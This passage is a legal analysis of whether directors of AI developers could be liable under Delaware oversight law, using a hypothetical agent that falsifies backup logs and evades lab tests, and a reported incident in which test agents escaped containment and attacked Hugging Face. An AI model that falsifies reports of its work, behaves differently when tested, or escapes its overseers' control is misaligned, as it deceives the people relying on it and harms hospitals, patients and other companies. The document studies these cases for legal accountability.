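Larkfield's directors could say the same about a rare malfunction. The comparison is imperfect because Citigroup's shareholders stood to profit from the risks that hurt them, while the hospitals' patients had no stake in Larkfield's profits. But in a derivative suit, harm to patients matters mainly because it costs the company money and because legislatures may have passed laws to protect patients.

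The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's main software product, affecting as many as 18,000 customers. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the attack. They also alleged that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years.

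Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called cybersecurity mission critical for a company of this kind but dismissed the suit. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law. Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, covered what companies disclose about cyber risk, not how they manage it. The shareholders did not claim that the New York Stock Exchange's cybersecurity guide was binding. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had received a briefing in February 2019. Nobody had told the directors about the password. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock gave, as SC Media (2023) reported.

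Glasscock wrote that no Delaware court had ever imposed liability for business risk alone, but that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith led to it. He was thinking of extreme conduct by directors, so a catastrophe that surprised a conscientious board would not qualify, however many people it hurt. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, reads too much into the phrase when it suggests that AI could create such a case because of how much harm it might do.

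Another of Glasscock's doubts would help Larkfield's shareholder. He questioned whether a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to anything SolarWinds' board had done, since the company was the hackers' victim. Larkfield's own product falsified the logs, with no outside criminal involved. If thieves had stolen the agent and used it to attack hospitals, the directors could rely on the SolarWinds case much more easily.

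### When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. If a framework is voluntary, a Delaware judge would probably treat a decision to depart from it much as Glasscock treated the stock exchange's guide. Investors might complain that the company had misled them, but the departure itself would not violate positive law.

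A legislature can change this by requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. California has such a law for the largest developers, and New York has enacted one. Suppose such a law covers Larkfield, which has promised in its framework not to sell any agent caught falsifying records in tests until an outside reviewer has confirmed a fix. Selling such an agent without the review would then be illegal. Larkfield's directors would also have to monitor whether the company was keeping its promise, as Blue Bell's directors had to monitor food safety.

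Directors who know about a violation are in a much worse legal position than directors who misjudge a danger. A Delaware company may pursue only lawful business, so the Massey ruling treats deliberate law-breaking as disloyal even when it is profitable. In 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The company had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety, regulators were citing it for more and more violations, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. In 2011 Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, concluded that shareholders' claims against Massey's directors and managers would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The independent directors had taken some steps on safety, but Strine thought the shareholders had alleged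 enough to suggest that those steps were not a sincere effort.

Strine refused a request to block Massey's sale to a competitor, but did not decide whether anyone was liable. He expected the claims to be hard to prove, partly because a manager who wanted profits from a mine had little reason to risk destroying it. The claims never reached trial. The Court of Chancery dismissed the derivative claims because the plaintiffs had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf once the sale closed, as Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) explains.

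Larkfield's directors had just as little reason to want hospitals to lose their records. But on Strine's reasoning, the disloyal act is knowingly breaking the safety law, so the shareholder would not have to show that anyone expected the deaths. She would have to connect the violation to the loss, for example by showing that an outside reviewer would have found the false logs.

The weakness of such a law is that the developer writes the promise. If Larkfield had promised only "appropriate" testing, it could hardly have violated its framework, and its directors could hardly have known of a violation. The Massey ruling gives lawyers good reason to recommend vague wording. A board may also be able to amend an inconvenient promise before a release instead of breaking it.

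### If the board had no channel for safety reports

Suppose Larkfield's engineers saw false logs in 30 of 1,000 test runs and recorded them in a database that no director had heard of. Suppose also that the board had no safety committee, never put safety on its agenda and had no rule about what managers must report. The shareholder would bring a no-system claim on facts very close to Blue Bell's.

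If a framework law applied, a judge would probably let the claim proceed. In Teligent, a similar recent case that Jenner & Block describe, the plaintiff alleged that the drug maker's directors and officers had failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with federal drug rules, and most of the claims survived. Without a safety statute, the outcome is harder to predict. The shareholder would say that Larkfield has one product and that patients' lives depend on it. The directors would reply that food and drug companies operate under detailed regulation, and that no Delaware court has held directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone.

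A single presentation on the agent's safety might have been enough to defend Larkfield's directors against the shareholder's claim. SolarWinds' board won even though the shareholders had found only one committee briefing in 26 months.

Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, advises boards to do far more than that. He wants a committee with expertise in the company's own industry to monitor legal compliance and the protection of people the business affects, because audit committees already have too much to do. He also wants directors to see for themselves how the AI works. His example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its hedge against a fall in its share price consisted almost entirely of its own shares, and Strine thinks the directors would have seen the flaw if they had asked managers to explain the hedge. Larkfield's directors could have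 asked what evidence, apart from the agent's own log, showed that a backup had succeeded. A board that never thought to ask would be careless, but it would be acting in bad faith only if its members knew they had made no real effort to hear about safety.

Larkfield's officers might be liable as well. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that after the McDonald's ruling, senior officers who work closely with AI systems must make sure that credible warnings reach those above them. Matera is writing about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, but an officer who kept test results from a developer's board would be in a similar position. Since most of Larkfield's directors would face a serious claim themselves, the shareholder could probably pursue the officer in the same suit.

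### If sound tests missed the problem

Now suppose that Larkfield had a safety committee, quarterly reports and outside reviewers, and that every test found no problems because the agent falsified its logs only on networks larger than the one in the laboratory. The board had a system, so the shareholder would need a red-flag claim, and she would have no red flag to cite. A judge would almost certainly dismiss the case. Wachtell Lipton wrote after the 2026 Boeing ruling that Delaware law demands "neither omniscience nor infallibility" from directors.

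Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared, and that holding directors liable for missing it would turn a rule about bad faith into one about negligence. But he also thinks evidence that the monitoring itself has failed can be a red flag, such as an unexplained fall in the number of alerts or whistleblower complaints that conflict with what the monitoring system shows.

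At Larkfield, that evidence might be a hospital's complaint about a missing backup that the log listed as complete, or a reviewer's note that the laboratory network was too small. If the directors received either and did not change the tests, the shareholder would have some basis for a claim. Her claim would be weaker if it relied on general knowledge that AI agents sometimes cheat. Citigroup's directors could read about the housing market in the newspapers, and Glasscock thought that ignoring warnings to a whole industry was bad practice but did not show bad faith.

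Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often difficult to understand why an AI model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring before an accident and diagnosis after it. This difficulty mostly protects directors in a suit that depends on bad faith, because it is harder to prove that they knew about a danger if the company's own engineers could not find it.

The same defence would not work after a second accident. After the hospitals lost their records, Larkfield's directors would know that the agent could falsify logs and that their tests could miss it. If they sold the next version after running the same tests, a court would treat the first accident as a red flag.

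### If the board read a warning and released anyway

Suppose instead that the head of safety told the directors in writing that the agent had falsified logs in 30 of 1,000 tests, that a fix had failed, and that hospitals could lose patient records. She recommended a three-month delay. A competitor was about to launch a similar product, and the board approved the release that afternoon.

If the directors knew that the release violated a framework law, the Massey reasoning would apply and the claim should survive. If the release broke no law, the outcome would be uncertain. A board that hears a warning and goes ahead has made a business decision, which the business judgment rule normally protects. In Delaware, a director acts in bad faith by pursuing something other than the company's interests, by intending to break the law, or by deliberately failing to act despite a known duty. Getting to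 market before a competitor serves the company's interests, at least as the directors see them. Knowing that strangers could get hurt would not by itself make them disloyal to Larkfield.

The 2026 Boeing ruling would help the directors. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), it should reassure companies that set ambitious targets after an informed assessment of the risks. But Larkfield's warning was much more specific than the general manufacturing risks Boeing's directors knew about, since it identified the malfunction, how often it occurred and who would suffer. The shareholder would rely on the eXp case. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that the court held that failing to respond in good faith to clear red flags can breach directors' duties. The directors would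 answer that eXp's red flags concerned sexual misconduct, some of it criminal, not a defect in a lawful product.

The judge would probably consider how the board responded to the warning. Directors who questioned the head of safety, limited the release to a few hospitals and required staff to check backups by hand would have a good chance of getting the case dismissed, even if those measures failed. A board that changed nothing would look more like the directors of Clovis, whose own papers accurately described the company's drug results. A judge might well allow a case against such a board to continue, but no Delaware decision requires it.

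The odd result is that, without a safety statute, directors who knew about the danger and debated it for an hour could be safer from liability than directors who had never arranged to hear about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

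California later sued OpenAI's corporate entities, without naming any executive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California makes these allegations in support of claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of directors' duties.

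A Delaware oversight case would depend largely on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, and on who did so. If the directors received reports of escaped agents and did nothing, a plaintiff would have a red-flag claim. If engineers overlooked the evidence and the board never saw it, the directors would have the same defence as Larkfield's board after its clean tests. The 80 incidents could also be important. Reports of repeated failures at OpenAI itself would be far stronger evidence than general warnings about AI, but only if the board received them.

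A claim that OpenAI's directors had no oversight system looks difficult. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by POLITICO, describes a binding agreement with the state that requires an internal OpenAI committee to review each model's safety and security. A committee that existed only on paper would not protect the directors, as Glasscock acknowledged in the SolarWinds case. A plaintiff would have to show that the committee did not function or that its members consciously neglected their work. However, OpenAI's directors could not argue, as SolarWinds' could, that their company was the victim of someone else's crime, because the intruders here were OpenAI's own agents.

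The attack happened during testing, before any release. The duty of oversight still applies, because it covers whatever the company does. But a board may never vote on a test, and a legal requirement that applies only at release would not cover one. If directors first ask about safety when managers propose a launch, the harm may already have occurred.

### A board that learned of a launch from social media

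OpenAI's earlier history provides some evidence that a board can be left uninformed about a release. In May 2026 Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, not from the company's leaders. She said she was "used to" the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). This is one witness's account, given in Elon Musk's suit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

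The testimony resembles the story of Larkfield's board, which had no channel for safety reports, but it does not show that OpenAI's board lacked one. A board can leave product launches to managers, and OpenAI's directors could have received safety reports even if they didn't know about ChatGPT's launch. An oversight claim would need evidence about whether those reports reached them.

Toner's remark that she was used to it could hurt the directors more than the surprise itself, because a director who has noticed that her reports are incomplete is more exposed to liability than one who believes they are complete. But in November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a decision that Toner's testimony linked to a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Although Altman returned within days, it would be hard to accuse directors of consciously neglecting their job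 after they had dismissed the person they believed was obstructing it.

### What public benefit status changes

Under section 365 of Delaware's company statute, directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of others. When a director strikes that balance, the same section treats her duties as satisfied if her decision is informed and free of any conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

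The Court of Chancery considered these provisions on 29 July 2026 in Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management, summarised in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price for its shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. The court held that this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with their duty to balance other interests. It did not decide whether judges should ask if the balance was reasonable. The plaintiffs lost because an independent committee had approved the sale, and they had complained only about shareholders' financial interests.

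The case was about a sale, but the statute protects any decision that involves this balance, which appears to include choosing between releasing a model now and testing it for longer. If Larkfield were a public benefit corporation, its directors could accept the three-month delay with little fear that shareholders would sue over lost revenue, although ordinary directors already have most of that freedom under the business judgment rule. The statute would also protect Larkfield's directors if they released the agent after weighing the warning, so public benefit status could make the shareholder's case harder to win.

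Directors with no channel for safety reports would get much less protection, since they never made an informed decision. But even a director who neglects the public benefit will rarely pay damages. Since 2020, under the statute, a director with no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith for purposes of exculpation merely by failing to balance the interests, unless the charter provides otherwise.

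No court appears to have decided whether section 365 protects directors who knowingly break the law. Its literal wording might protect them if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest. But a judge seems much more likely to rule against them, on the grounds that no person of sound judgment would approve such a decision and that public benefit corporations, like other Delaware companies, may pursue only lawful business.

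OpenAI's directors have less freedom than section 365 would give them, because the company's commitments to Delaware's attorney general stop them from weighing shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. The agreement with California adds the committee review of each model.

Because these commitments are agreements with public officials rather than statutes, a Delaware court would have to decide whether knowingly breaching them counts as breaking the law. In the suit that settled during trial in 2025, Meta's shareholders similarly alleged that its directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Their claims survived a motion to dismiss. A plaintiff could make a similar argument if OpenAI released a model without the committee's review. The argument would be far weaker if the committee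 had reviewed the model and honestly but wrongly judged the danger acceptable.

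## Who can sue the directors of an AI company, and who has?

Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, so a patient harmed by an AI agent cannot bring one without owning shares, and neither can an engineer who warned about it. Even a shareholder has to get through several procedural stages, and the directors can win at any of them before a court decides whether they did anything wrong.

### Owning shares at the right time

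Section 327 in the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* requires the plaintiff to have owned shares during the events she complains about, or to have received them later by operation of law, such as by inheritance. She must also keep them until the case ends, which Massey's shareholders could not do after the takeover. One share is normally enough, so a listed company has very many potential plaintiffs.

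A private AI developer has far fewer shareholders who might sue than a public company does. Its shares belong mainly to founders, employees, investment funds and business partners. Employees who sue risk their jobs, and funds that sue may not get into the next financing round. Large investors can also press complaints privately, especially if they have a seat on the board.

### Requesting the company's records

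A plaintiff needs specific facts to survive a motion to dismiss, but she normally can't use the court's powers to collect evidence until she has survived it. Section 220 of Delaware's company statute partly solves this by letting shareholders inspect company records before they sue. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough et al., 2025) explains how the legislature narrowed that right in March 2025. By default, a shareholder now gets only formal papers, such as minutes and the materials prepared for board meetings, and many categories are limited to the last three years. To get emails and other records, she must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that she needs those specific records.

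Justifying a request is much easier. The shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. In a July 2025 case about Amazon, the Delaware Supreme Court called this the lowest possible burden of proof. The shareholder in that case relied on antitrust lawsuits and investigations that had moved beyond untested allegations, although no court had decided them. In a case about the media company Paramount Global, Vice Chancellor Laster accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources. According to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026), a divided Supreme Court affirmed his order in March 2026 but allowed evidence that emerges after the request only in exceptional circumstances.

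The Paramount ruling should help shareholders of AI companies, because an employee worried about safety may talk to a reporter without giving her name. But the 2025 limits could hurt shareholders more than the ruling helps them. At Larkfield, the invented company whose agent falsified backup logs, engineers recorded the false logs in a database that no director had heard of. A shareholder would get the board's minutes, and the lack of any mention of safety in them would support a no-system claim, as it did at Blue Bell. But to show that an officer had hidden the test results, the shareholder would probably need the database or the officer's emails. To get them, she would have to prove that she needed those specific records, which she had never seen. A shareholder of GenScript, a biotechnology company, failed to meet this standard at a trial in December 2025, according to the Delaware Court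 of Chancery's *Final Post-Trial Order*.

A company with poor minutes gets less protection, because a court can order it to produce the "functional equivalent" of the missing papers. Holmes and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep detailed minutes. They add that a judge deciding a motion to dismiss can now consider everything the company handed over, so a plaintiff gains little by quoting one alarming slide without the rest of the presentation.

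### Asking the board, or showing that it would be futile

A shareholder who asks the board to sue concedes that the directors can judge the matter fairly, and the business judgment rule then protects the board's decision if it refuses. Most plaintiffs therefore argue that asking would have been futile. Delaware's current test for futility comes from its Supreme Court's decision in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021).

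Facebook, as Meta was then called, had planned to change its share structure so that Mark Zuckerberg could reduce his shareholding and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan. Goodwin's *United Food's "New" Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021) puts the cost to the company at $21.8 million for its defence and another $68.7 million in the settlement. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit over those costs. To decide whether the fund should have asked the board first, the court considered three questions about each director:

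1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to at least one question is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder can sue without first asking the board. The pension fund failed this test. Holland & Knight (2021) noted that claims of carelessness do not help the shareholder on the second question when the company's charter has an exculpation clause. So a shareholder with an oversight claim usually needs a serious case of bad faith against half the board, or evidence that the remaining directors are too close to the people she accuses.

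Reed Hastings, one of the directors whose independence the pension fund challenged, now sits on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, listed six directors and one vacancy in early October. Common shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission, had appointed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A shareholder who objected to something the chief executive had done might persuade a court that neither sibling could judge it impartially, but she would still need to show the same of one more director on a board of six, or two more on a full board of seven.

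Anthropic says its trustees choose a majority of its directors and are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trustees' independence is supposed to protect the company's public mission, but it would also help the directors argue that they could fairly decide whether to sue a founder.

A plaintiff who gets past these stages can obtain internal documents and question witnesses under oath. The board can still appoint a committee of independent directors, which can investigate the claims and ask the court to end the case. Blue Bell's committee, however, at first decided that the company should pursue the claims. A judge must approve any settlement, because the claim belongs to the company and the plaintiff is bargaining on behalf of every shareholder.

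### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). Revell (2026) reported that it set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anyone who buys a share is now a potential plaintiff, but only for events after the purchase. For example, someone who first bought in November cannot bring a derivative suit over a release that the board approved in October.

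The listing made a bigger difference to suits over the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. Under section 367 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the plaintiffs must own, individually or jointly, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,100 shares. Many pension funds could meet the $2 million threshold alone, and small shareholders could meet it together.

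They would probably still lose, because section 365 protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest. The protection does not cover decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Cook, in the Drakes Landing case, took this exception to mean corporate waste, which is roughly giving away the company's assets for almost nothing. A decision to release a model early to earn revenue would hardly ever qualify as waste.

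Under the statute's wording, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not bring this kind of suit alone. It holds a single share with no economic rights, so it has neither 2% of the shares nor $2 million of stock. Its real power is removing the directors it elects.

The 2% rule applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty. A Caremark claim enforces the duty of loyalty, so a shareholder with a single share should be able to bring one. Directors might reply that a complaint about how much testing the board paid for is really a complaint about the balancing duty. A shareholder could avoid that argument more easily by alleging that the board had no way of hearing about test results.

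Anthropic's public shareholders cannot vote the board out. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founder control doesn't stop anyone from suing, and if anything it makes lawsuits more important, because shareholders unhappy with the board can do little else except sell.

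The listing also exposed directors to a direct claim by investors. Under the federal Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company's directors personally over a material misstatement in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. A director can escape liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the document. The buyers do not have to prove bad faith, but they must have lost money on their shares. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it hard for investors to claim they were not warned that AI was dangerous. They would have a better claim if the company had described a particular failure as a possibility when it knew the failure had already happened.

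### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding for bringing derivative suits, up to 3% of outstanding shares. The minimum applies only if a company adopts it in its governing documents. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% threshold would require $30 billion of stock.

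A Texas threshold can block far more suits than Delaware's 2% rule because it applies to derivative claims generally, including claims that directors acted in bad faith. If SpaceX used the full 3%, almost no one except its largest investors could bring a derivative suit over harm caused by an xAI model. The threshold would not affect a suit by the people the model injured.

OpenAI was still planning its stock-market listing in May 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put its value at $852 billion. Delaware's 2% minimum shareholding would be worth about $17 billion at an unlisted public benefit corporation of that size. A listing would reduce the minimum to $2 million, as it did at Anthropic, but might also lead OpenAI to seek looser safety commitments. An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if a disappointing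 valuation led OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement.

### Who can enforce a charity's mission?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has no shareholders, so its directors do not face shareholder suits. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can sue if directors misuse charitable assets. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI before letting its restructuring proceed, and they are best placed to enforce those commitments. They can also choose not to act, and a member of the public generally cannot make them.

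Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. According to Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), he argued that he and others had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a public-interest organisation, and that its conversion diverted charitable assets to private gain. He wanted the court to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and undo the restructuring.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and included Helen Toner's testimony about how little OpenAI's board was told. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so there was no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he planned to appeal. The case would have been a poor test of liability for a dangerous model anyway, because it was about the use of charitable assets, and the judge,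 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of AI".

### The suits over training data

Shareholders of several large technology companies filed derivative suits over AI in 2026. Three of them followed much the same pattern.

| Company | Filed | Federal court | Individuals sued | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 24 April 2026 | Northern District of California | 14 current and former directors and officers | Breach of duty, waste, misleading proxy statements, securities fraud |
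| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | Western District of Washington | 14 directors and officers | Breach of duty, misleading proxy statements |
| Alphabet | 11 November 2026 | Northern District of California | 13 directors and officers | Breach of duty, unjust enrichment, misleading proxy statements |

All the claims are allegations. The D&O Diary described the Adobe and Microsoft complaints shortly after each was filed, before any judge had ruled on them. Alphabet had not yet responded when *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reported on its case on 29 November. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that Apple's directors and executives face a similar suit in a California federal court.

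The Adobe plaintiff alleges that the company trained small language models on pirated books and that its leaders knew. The plaintiff also blames the copyright dispute for a fall of more than 25% in Adobe's share price. The Microsoft plaintiff alleges that the board approved the main decisions about AI while the company violated copyright law and concealed problems with Copilot, its AI assistant. Investors filed a separate class action in the same month, alleging that Microsoft exaggerated its success with AI.

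Phil Rosen, the Alphabet plaintiff, makes the broadest claims. He alleges that Google trained its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recordings of people's voices, in breach of copyright law and an Illinois law on biometric data. He also says that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) reports that he is seeking an unspecified amount of damages for Alphabet and changes to how its board oversees compliance.

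The SolarWinds shareholders lost because they could not point to a broken law, a difficulty these plaintiffs mostly avoid. The Adobe and Alphabet complaints both accuse executives of an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach and describe it as bad faith. This resembles the Massey theory that knowingly breaking the law is disloyal. Copyright claims fit that theory well because rights holders had already sued the companies, and records of the training data can show what a company copied. Plaintiffs can also point to large payments, such as the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle a copyright case.

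The directors have good answers, though. The D&O Diary expects Adobe's directors to rely on the usual defences of the demand requirement and the business judgment rule. Rosen names ten Alphabet directors, and if they make up the whole board, he has to disqualify at least five of them. The obvious candidates are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Rosen also singles out the three members of the audit committee for their extra responsibilities, but membership of a committee does not show that someone knowingly ignored a violation. He bases most of his allegations on his lawyers' investigation and expects to find more evidence through discovery, but he is unlikely to get discovery unless the case survives dismissal.

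The defendants can also dispute that the training was illegal. If a judge decides that the law was too unsettled for directors to have knowingly broken it, directors of AI developers could make the same argument about a vague safety statute. If a judge lets one of the cases proceed, it would become easier to sue a board that approved a release it knew would break a clear safety rule.

All four suits are about how companies obtained training data or what they told investors, and a case about a misaligned model would need different evidence. But derivative suits can also follow injuries to people. The D&O Diary mentions one that accuses Uber's directors of allowing practices that led to extensive litigation over sexual harassment and assault. It expects other kinds of AI litigation, including tort claims, to lead to suits against directors in the same way.

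### The company's loss and the public's loss

A successful derivative suit compensates the company for its own loss, which may be a small part of the harm. Suppose Larkfield's false backup logs cost patients and hospitals $10 billion. Larkfield settles their claims for $800 million and loses another $200 million in cancelled contracts. Its shareholder can seek at most $1 billion from the directors, a tenth of what the patients and hospitals lost. If she settles for $100 million and her lawyers receive a quarter of it, Larkfield gets $75 million, which is 0.75% of the patients' and hospitals' losses, and none of it goes to them.

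The amount at stake for the directors depends heavily on how much the victims can make Larkfield pay. If the victims recovered their full $10 billion, the shareholder could try to recover more than $10 billion from the directors. If the victims recovered nothing because they could not prove which product had failed, she could sue over only the $200 million in lost contracts. The directors might argue that the release had made Larkfield money overall, and a profit could make it hard to show that the company had lost anything, even if the release had broken the law.

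Victims have a better chance of receiving some of the money if the company goes bankrupt. If Larkfield could not pay its debts, a bankruptcy trustee could take over its claims against the directors and use any money recovered to pay creditors. Those creditors would include hospitals and bereaved families with unpaid claims, although lenders with security over Larkfield's assets might be paid first.

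James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors over harm to the wider economy. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should not increase its profits at the expense of the rest of the economy. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company and do not have to protect the value of shareholders' other investments.

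A settlement can still help the public if it changes how the company operates. The safety terms in Boeing's settlement may have been worth more to passengers than the money. But a shareholder's lawyers do not represent passengers or patients, and they can accept weaker safety terms in return for a larger payment if a judge finds the deal fair to the company.

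## Can an executive be convicted without knowing of the danger?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor can convict an executive of a small group of offences without proving that the executive knew anything was wrong. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs in which the defendants received small fines, but judges have since used it to send executives to prison.

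### Dotterweich and the mislabelled drugs

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act bans shipments of drugs that are adulterated (roughly, impure or substandard) or misbranded (falsely or inadequately labelled). The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeals court reversed his conviction, reasoning that only the company could commit the offence unless it was merely a front for him.

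The Supreme Court restored the conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) by a vote of five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, pointed out that a company can act only through people. He admitted that it could be harsh to convict a manager who knew nothing of the violation. But he thought Congress had preferred to put that hardship on people who could at least find out the rules before selling drugs, rather than on customers, who were "wholly helpless". He refused to define which employees stand in a "responsible relation" to a violation, and trusted prosecutors, trial judges and juries to decide.

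Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the shipments, and Murphy would not convict a man because of his job title unless Congress had plainly told courts to.

### Park and the rodents in the warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found mouse droppings and a gnawed bale of Jello in the Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned that March, the Baltimore warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating food. Acme pleaded guilty to five counts of letting food become adulterated, but Park went to trial.

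Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. After the second letter he had spoken to the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would fix the problem. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he conceded on cross-examination that he was responsible for sanitation across the company, and that the people in charge of it were mostly the same in both cities. He also agreed that the trouble in Baltimore showed his system "wasn't working perfectly".

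The trial judge told the jurors that being president did not by itself make Park guilty. They could convict him even if he had taken no part in the violation and had not consciously done wrong, provided that his position gave him authority and responsibility in the situation. They found him guilty on all five counts, and he was fined $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial, ruling that the jury also had to find some "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence.

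Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, disagreed and upheld the conviction for a majority of six. Under his opinion, a prosecutor has to prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. Someone at the company violated a statute that allows this kind of liability.
2. The executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
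3. He failed to do so.

An executive with this authority must look for violations, correct them, and set up measures to prevent them. Burger called the duty demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. He allowed one defence, that the law does not require anything "objectively impossible". An executive who claims he was powerless must produce some evidence of it. The government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

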